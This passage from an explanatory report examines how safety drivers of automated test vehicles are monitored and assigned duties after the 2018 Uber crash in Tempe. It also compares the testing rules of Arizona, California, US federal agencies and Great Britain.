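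Attention monitors can also miss a lot, as *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* illustrates. Seven people in Sydney took turns acting as a safety driver over 25 laps of a city route. An infrared camera recorded which way each person's head was turned, while the car's sensors located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers calculated what share of these each person had faced at a busy junction. An algorithm that groups similar cases then labelled ten laps as low attention and fifteen as regular.

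The system measured only how far the head turned left or right. It did not track the eyes, so it could count a driver as facing the road while she looked down at a phone in her lap. It considered objects up to 15 metres ahead, which a car at 45 mph covers in about three-quarters of a second. The algorithm sorted the laps into two groups by comparing them with each other, so a "low" label does not mean that the person would have missed a hazard.

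More precise eye tracking would solve some of these problems, but it would not identify a driver who sees a pedestrian and waits for the car to brake. A company can use cameras to help show that its drivers are alert, but it needs to test them with staged failures to show that they respond correctly.

### What industry guidance asks of safety drivers

In November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its report, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a voluntary best practice for testing Level 4 and 5 systems. Under AVSC (2019), a safety driver's only responsibility while the automated driving system is driving is to keep the car safe, by anticipating failures and controlling the car if one occurs. Logging events, as Uber's driver did in March 2018, adds a second duty.

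The consortium recommends at least three years of driving experience, whereas Uber had accepted some applicants with one year. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. Training covers the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor, so that drivers know when to trust the car less. Trainees have to pass a written exam and a driving test before they start learning the ADS.

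AVSC also recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, with a clear division of labour and freedom for either to raise a concern. It warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as errors become rarer. A company that reads "early-stage" narrowly could therefore remove the second person just as the driver becomes more likely to stop watching.

SAE International, the engineering standards body that defined the six levels of automation, also gives guidance on training and road tests with a safety driver on board in *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018. SAE International intended this revision to add the consortium's advice and to turn J3018 from an information report into a recommended practice. A standards catalogue from May 2026 lists the December 2020 edition as current.

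J3018 has two gaps that matter for assigning duties. It leaves out remote test drivers because SAE International thought too little was known about such testing to offer even preliminary guidance. A company that relied on a teleoperator as its safety backup would have to write its own rules. J3018 also doesn't cover what data to collect about cars and drivers or how long to keep it, although it includes a reminder to maintain procedures that an auditor can check. Uber's patchy records of its video checks in 2018 were partly a problem of data collection and retention.

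UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, is the best-known standard for building and assessing safety cases. It is less directly useful here because it covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it suits the finished car better than the road tests that come before it. The third edition, still the most recent in June 2026, added self-driving trucks.

A company can still use the safety case format. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as an argument about a particular application in a specified environment. An argument about daytime driving in a quiet suburb would therefore not cover North Mill Avenue at night, and an argument that assumed two people on board would not cover a car with only one.

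### The duties owed to a pedestrian crossing midblock

The table lists five duties that could have protected Herzberg. For each duty, it gives what the NTSB and news reports revealed about Uber in March 2018 and a suggestion for closing the gap.

| Duty | Owner in March 2018 | Means to perform it | Evidence that it was performed | Who checked | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
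| Make the software expect people to cross midblock | Software engineers, none publicly named | Control of the code | None published | Nobody identified | One engineer in charge of predicting pedestrians' paths; a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle before each release |
| Watch the road and brake | The safety driver on shift | Steering and brakes, but no timely warning and a tablet to operate | Cabin video | Her supervisor, who had apparently never reviewed her video | A second watcher, a gaze alert and no tablet task |
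| Check that drivers watch the road | 16 supervisors, with no set number of checks | Cabin video | Records of violations only | Nobody identified | A weekly number of checks per driver, all logged, with the safety department sampling the log |
| Compare the route's hazards with the limits of the software and drivers | Nobody | Facts scattered across departments | None | Nobody | A safety manager outside operations who approves each route in writing |
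| Slow or stop testing when the risk is too high | Head of operations, who also ran the tests | Authority over operations, but no safety background | One known case, over harsh braking | Nobody identified | A head of safety with the power to stop the cars and a deadline for answering concerns |

Naming an owner for each of the five duties would have fixed only part of the problem, because four of them already had one. Those owners lacked other things, such as time, expertise or anyone to check their work.

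If Uber had assigned a named person to compare hazards, that person would probably have found several other gaps. A manager who had to approve testing on North Mill Avenue in writing would have needed to ask what protected a pedestrian crossing midblock, and then how Uber knew its drivers were watching.

One named person per duty is also not enough. Uber's cars in Tempe ran for most of the day and night, so no one person could always be available to stop a test. Each duty needs an owner for every shift, a deputy and a handover. If a manager leaves and the list isn't updated, nobody holds that manager's duties.

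### Signatures and paperwork

A sceptic could object that a table of duties might become one more document that employees sign and forget. Uber already had a phone ban, a drug-testing policy and a manager with safety duties, and none of them worked well.

Assigning a duty to a named person could even do harm. After the crash, Uber moved its phone policy into a separate document that each driver had to sign, which the NTSB considered an improvement on including it in a booklet. A signature shows that a driver knew the rule, but it does little to stop her from using her phone, and it makes her easier to blame afterwards. A company that assigned duties without the means to perform them would be creating what Elish calls moral crumple zones, having chosen in advance who would take the blame.

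The columns for means and evidence are the best protection against this. If either is blank, the company should treat the duty as unassigned, even if someone is named. Owners should also be able to refuse a duty in writing when they lack the time or authority for it. The company would then have to provide what they lack or change the test.

Checks also have to examine what people do. In December 2021, AVSC reported that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited the self-driving company Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. An outside auditor has less reason than a manager to overlook a gap. But an auditor who reads only the procedures can confirm only that supervisors are supposed to review video. The auditor would have to check the logs and some of the recordings to find out whether they do.

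The number of checks should follow from what they need to catch. Suppose a driver uses a phone during 1 in 10 of her ten-minute stretches of driving, and a supervisor watches k of these stretches at random. Then

chance of catching her at least once = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

Reviewing one clip a week gives a 72 percent chance of catching the driver within 12 weeks. Reviewing four a week gives the same chance within three weeks and takes about 40 minutes of a supervisor's time per week. A manager can use these figures to decide how long a driver's habit should go unnoticed, whereas an instruction to make occasional spot checks leaves that to chance.

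### When monitoring adds to the driver's work

Cabin cameras may make the safety driver's job harder. She could set off the chime by checking a side street or a mirror for a few seconds, even though her job requires such checks. She might then keep her eyes on the road ahead to avoid reports to her supervisor, and see less of what is around her. She would also learn to ignore the chime if it often sounded in error. If the chime is reliable, she might look away more freely and rely on it to alert her, which would be automation complacency about the monitor.

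These risks are better reasons to design the cameras carefully than to remove them. Uber's system needed no input from the driver, so it took less of her attention than the tablet did. The company also gave the tablet to the second crew member, which probably relieved the driver of more work than the camera added. Engineers can reduce false alarms by treating a look towards traffic at a junction differently from a look down at the console. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system as a coaching tool, and drivers have less reason to try to fool a camera if an occasional chime leads to a conversation instead of a penalty.

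Monitoring also creates work for supervisors. Companies may forget to allow time for it, and the reports would then go unread. A supervisor with 16 drivers who each set off five reports a day would spend four hours a day reviewing video if each report took three minutes.

### Measured effects and matters of judgement

Rest breaks and individual feedback have the most direct experimental support, from Mackworth's clock test and Cymek's 2018 experiment with pairs. Both used short laboratory tasks, so they support the direction of Uber's changes but not its specific two-hour and four-hour limits. The evidence for a second crew member is mixed.

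The evidence for gaze alerts is weaker. A chime can clearly prompt a driver to look up, but the Sydney experiment did not test whether monitoring led anyone to catch more failures. Uber's documents showed full compliance with its drug policy after the crash, which the NTSB accepted. This is evidence that the drug tests took place, but it doesn't establish that they made driving safer.

The case for the independent safety department, the reporting channel and the safety management system rests on judgement. The NTSB thought Uber's organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it based this on the company's plans and on experience in other industries. Uber's later crash record could not have shown whether a new department made testing safer, because the company had also changed its route, speeds, crews and software.

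Companies could get better evidence without waiting for crashes by recording how many staged failures drivers miss, how long drivers look away from the road, and how many days pass between a safety concern and a decision on it. A company about to install gaze alerts could fit them to half of its cars first, assign drivers to the two halves at random, and compare the results after a month.

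## What governments require of companies that test

Uber began monitoring its safety drivers in real time only after the Tempe crash. Before the crash, neither Arizona nor the federal government had asked the company how it kept them attentive. Rules since then differ in whom they hold responsible for a hazard before and after a crash, and in whether a person still supervises the car.

### Oversight of the Tempe tests

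Arizona's governor set the state's testing rules by executive order. Under the order of August 2015, someone inside or outside the car had to be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order took effect on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies that tested with nobody in the car to declare in writing, among other things, that the car could reach a safe state if its ADS failed. The declaration was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the NTSB found that the state had no process for checking it.

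A company with a person on board did not have to submit even that declaration and only had to follow the same laws as ordinary traffic. In effect, Arizona treated the safety driver as enough protection, much as Uber's engineers did, without asking whether the driver was paying attention.

Federal guidance covered more subjects but was voluntary. NHTSA listed 12 areas of safety, such as data recording and how a car communicates with people, and invited companies to describe their approach in a self-assessment. It encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor driver attention. Uber submitted a self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

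By January 2019, California alone had approved 62 companies to test with a safety driver, but NHTSA had received only 16 self-assessments by late that year. Even if all 16 came from companies with California permits, most permit holders had not submitted one, though some of them may not have been testing.

NHTSA seems to have relied on companies to assess their own safety. In a December 2020 notice, it described developers as doing rigorous safety analysis before testing prototypes on public roads. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) called this view "probably unrealistic", citing the Tempe and Las Vegas shuttle crashes. The notice came after both crashes, so it doesn't show what officials believed in 2018. But it is more direct evidence of one party relying on another than anything published about Uber's managers.

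Arizona had the power to stop dangerous tests but had not assigned anyone to look for them. The governor used that power eight days after the fatal crash, telling the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing.

### What became of the 2019 recommendations

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it cannot make rules. In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing officials. It asked for replies within 90 days. The status of each recommendation in the table comes mainly from NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a list updated on 21 April 2026, and NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

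| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads | Open, "unacceptable response" |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor their drivers | Open, "unacceptable response" |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting a response |
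| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting a response |
| AAMVA | Tell all states about the crash and encourage them to take the same two steps | Closed in December 2020, "acceptable action" |
| Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

In March 2020, NHTSA refused to make the reports compulsory and asked the NTSB to classify its reply as acceptable, but the NTSB did not. The NTSB's recommendations to Arizona were still awaiting a response more than six years after the letter. The state set up a research institute for automated vehicles in October 2018, but when the NTSB adopted its report a year later, another company could still test there exactly as Uber had.

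The two closed recommendations led to less change than their status suggests. AAMVA only had to inform and encourage states, so it could meet its recommendation without any state changing its rules. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber more than three years after Uber had sold its self-driving division, so the closure is not evidence that Uber ever finished the system.

### The arguments for light rules and for prior approval

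NHTSA (2020) explained its refusal in a letter to the NTSB. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the safety information in a self-assessment, and it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. The agency's guidance also treated road testing as necessary for developing the technology. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport research group, the agency's acting head, James Owens, said at a 2019 Senate hearing that standards would come once the technology had been proven. He wanted to proceed slowly to avoid stifling innovation.

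Delaying autonomous cars can lead to more deaths if the finished cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. Sumwalt told the same committee that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, about 100 a day, and that human error was directly linked to most of these deaths. This is a strong reason not to delay a safer car, but a weaker reason to let companies test without review, because a review takes time only once, while a fatal crash can stop a programme for months, as it did at Uber.

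States also compete for jobs. KTAR's *Two US senators press companies for details about self-driving car programs* reports that Arizona's governor used light regulation to attract Uber after its troubled start in San Francisco. Strict rules in one state may therefore push a risky test into another state without preventing it. This supports a national minimum as much as it supports light rules, since a company could not avoid a federal requirement by moving to another state.

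Supporters of prior approval reply to NHTSA that approving a test is different from approving a finished car. The NTSB accepted that nobody had a good standard for measuring how well an ADS recognises what its sensors detect, but it thought officials could still judge whether a test's safeguards, taken together, were suitable. For example, they could ask how many people sit in Uber's test cars, how fast the cars go and who reviews the cabin video, without having to measure the software.

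The NTSB's Jennifer Homendy thought voluntary wording was itself a failing. According to FreightWaves, she said that after 14 years of writing laws she knew the difference between "should" and "shall". Her colleague Bruce Landsberg responded to the concern that rules would freeze a young technology by pointing out that regulators can change them as they gain experience.

Pennsylvania's experience suggests that a review can be useful and quick enough for companies to accept. After the Tempe crash, which strongly influenced its guidance, the state asked companies to apply for permits. Anyone testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or a driver with enhanced training. All six companies testing there applied, although the state could not compel them to. Officials asked each company for more information before approving it. These requests show that officials read the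 applications, but they don't show whether the tests became safer.

The NTSB conceded that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules worked. A state review can also lead managers and officials to rely on each other in new ways. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that companies wanted the permit partly because it served as the state's stamp of approval. A manager who treats that approval as proof of safety may check less carefully, while the officials who granted it count on the manager to keep the promises in the application.

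### Who answers before and after a crash

The next table compares the main rules. "Testing" means a company is still assessing an unfinished system, and "deployed" means it is offering the vehicle for public use.

| Rules | Before a crash | After a crash | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, testing with a safety driver, March 2018 | The company, with no plan to submit | The driver under traffic law; the state can suspend the company's testing | In force at the time |
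| US federal, testing and deployed | The company, with no approval of its safety plan | The company reports the crash; NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall | In force |
| California, testing with a safety driver | The company, after the state reviews its application | The company for damages and traffic violations; the driver may also answer | In force, with some parts phased in |
| California, deployed | The company, after staged testing and a review of its safety case | The company | In force, with some parts phased in |
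| Great Britain, trials with a safety driver | The trial organisation and the driver | The driver under ordinary road law; the organisation may also be liable | Road law in force; the trial code is guidance |
| Great Britain, authorised self-driving vehicles | The authorised company | The authorised company, with the person in the seat shielded from many driving offences | Act passed in 2024; main scheme needs regulations |

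Every rule in the table makes a company responsible in some way before a crash, but only some require it to convince anyone outside the company. None of the rules specifies which manager must compare the software's limits with the drivers' behaviour, a task that nobody at Uber had.

### California's testing permits

California adopted its first testing rules in 2014 and a major revision on 28 April 2026. The new rules, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road, supervise the automated driving system (ADS) and be able to take over immediately.

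The company must identify each driver to the department and certify that they are competent. Before driving a car on public roads, it must test the car under controlled conditions as close as practicable to those in which it plans to drive, and reasonably conclude that the car is safe in those conditions. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. If it changes its driver training programme, it must submit a revised application.

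The revised rules also require companies to describe their safety case when they apply, even if a safety driver will be on board. The description must cover all four parts of a safety management system and give examples of safety incidents and how the company dealt with them. The department reviews the description, can consult outside experts, and must reject an application if the company fails to correct deficiencies.

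This would have been a serious obstacle for Uber in early 2018, when it had no formal safety plan and no safety manager. A capable reviewer could have asked who decided whether the software was fit for North Mill Avenue. But the company writes the description of its own practices, so a reviewer might read that supervisors check cabin video without learning that they seldom do. The list of elements in the safety case also has no separate entry for whether safety drivers stay attentive. The list is not exhaustive, so reviewers can ask about attentiveness under operational safety, but a company could more easily cover it only briefly.

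The fees are a small burden. An application costs $3,600 for up to 10 cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each additional group of that size. A programme as large as Uber's in Tempe, with 40 cars and 254 drivers, would pay about $4,200. The time needed to prepare the evidence and answer questions is a greater burden.

In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a minimum of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles.

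These minimums ensure some experience, but they are weak evidence of safety. If serious failures come at random at a rate of r per mile, then

chance of no serious failure in n miles = e^(−rn)

A car that averages one serious failure every 17,000 miles has about a 5 percent chance of completing California's 50,000-mile minimum for the first phase without one. Uber's fleet had driven its 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, or some 560,000 miles, more than 11 times that minimum. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the safety case to judge whether a car is safe.

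The data a state requires can also change how companies test. California used to require companies to report each year how often the ADS disengaged, meaning that the system or the driver ended automated driving. The NTSB, citing Koopman and Osyk, warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the ADS continue in riskier situations. The 2026 rules focus instead on system failures, cars stuck in traffic and hard braking. This reduces that incentive but may create another, because a company could report fewer hard stops by restricting the ADS's braking, as Uber did for other reasons. Officials would need to read braking figures alongside collisions and near misses.

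California has also made companies more accountable for violations. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The definition of the notice does not exclude cars with a safety driver. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in bad weather without suspending its whole programme.

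The safety driver may still be responsible too. Explaining earlier rules, the California DMV (2018) said the driver had to obey traffic law whether or not the car was driving itself, except where safety required otherwise. Where the company and the driver both have a duty, both can be held responsible when the car runs a red light. This is fairer than choosing one of them, because the company's software ran the light and the driver failed to stop the car.

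### Federal crash reports and Tesla's redactions

Federal oversight of automated cars still happens mostly after something has gone wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA uses its investigation and recall powers to evaluate the cars' safety. In April 2026, the NTSB found that there was still no federal requirement for companies to manage safety risks when testing automated driving systems on public roads.

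NHTSA's main source of information is Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving test or deployed vehicles. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious ADS crash, such as one that kills someone or involves a pedestrian. It must report less serious crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of property damage. Companies previously had one day to file an initial report of a serious crash. The change reduced paperwork, but it also meant that NHTSA could learn of these crashes several days later.

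The order lets a company claim that parts of its report, including the written account of the crash, are confidential business information. Tesla did this for its robotaxis. NHTSA received the accounts, but the public learned of the teleoperators' part in the two Austin crashes only when Tesla's accounts came out in May 2026, ten months after the first crash.

Companies can reasonably keep some information secret, since a detailed account of a crash might reveal how their software works. Saying that a person was driving remotely reveals little about the software, but it changes who might be responsible. A reader who doesn't know a person was driving might blame the ADS for a crash that a teleoperator caused, and other companies could not learn from it. NHTSA could require companies to publish who was in control while letting them withhold technical details.

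Even a complete crash database would miss most of the warning signs in Tempe, because companies file no crash report when a driver looks away from the road without crashing or when a supervisor never watches the video. NHTSA's crash-reporting order can help the agency find a dangerous pattern once crashes occur, but it cannot replace a review of how a company supervises its drivers.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme, AV STEP, that would go further. Companies that joined would submit information about their operations and independent assessments of their safety practices, with different requirements for cars that still rely on a person as a backup. Participation would be voluntary, so the programme as proposed would not meet the NTSB's recommendation to cover every company. NHTSA has also planned changes to vehicle standards written for cars with human drivers. Those changes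 cover how a finished car may be built, such as whether it needs manual controls, and would not decide who must keep a safety driver attentive during a test.

### Trials and authorised vehicles in Great Britain

Britain regulates supervised trials very differently from finished self-driving cars. The government's *Code of Practice: automated vehicle trialling* permits a trial on public roads if a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, is ready and able to take control. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and the trial must comply with ordinary road law. Under the code, the organisation should also prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version.

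The British code is guidance, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but a court may consider a company's failure to follow it when deciding who is liable. Companies therefore have a legal reason to follow the code, although no official has to approve the safety case before a trial begins. Britain's system is closer to the voluntary American approach than to California's permits.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate system for vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without supervision. The government authorises the vehicle, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for making sure it continues to meet the required standard. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving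 false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

Some authorised vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can drive but does not have to watch the road while the vehicle drives itself. The Act protects this person from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The protection has exceptions. For example, the user must take over when the vehicle gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

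This reverses the pattern that Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the law moves responsibility from the person in the seat towards the company that controls the software. But the law would not have protected someone in the position of Uber's safety driver. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, and a safety driver's job is to do that monitoring. A person supervising a prototype therefore keeps a driver's legal duties, even though the prototype is more likely to fail than an authorised car.

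The difference is reasonable because a user-in-charge is allowed to look away, while a safety driver is there because the car cannot yet be trusted. Giving safety drivers the same immunity could weaken one of their reasons to watch. Parliament could instead have required companies to keep their safety drivers attentive and properly supported, without removing the drivers' own duty.

The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but the main authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. Until the scheme is running, no cars are authorised, so the protection for users-in-charge cannot apply.
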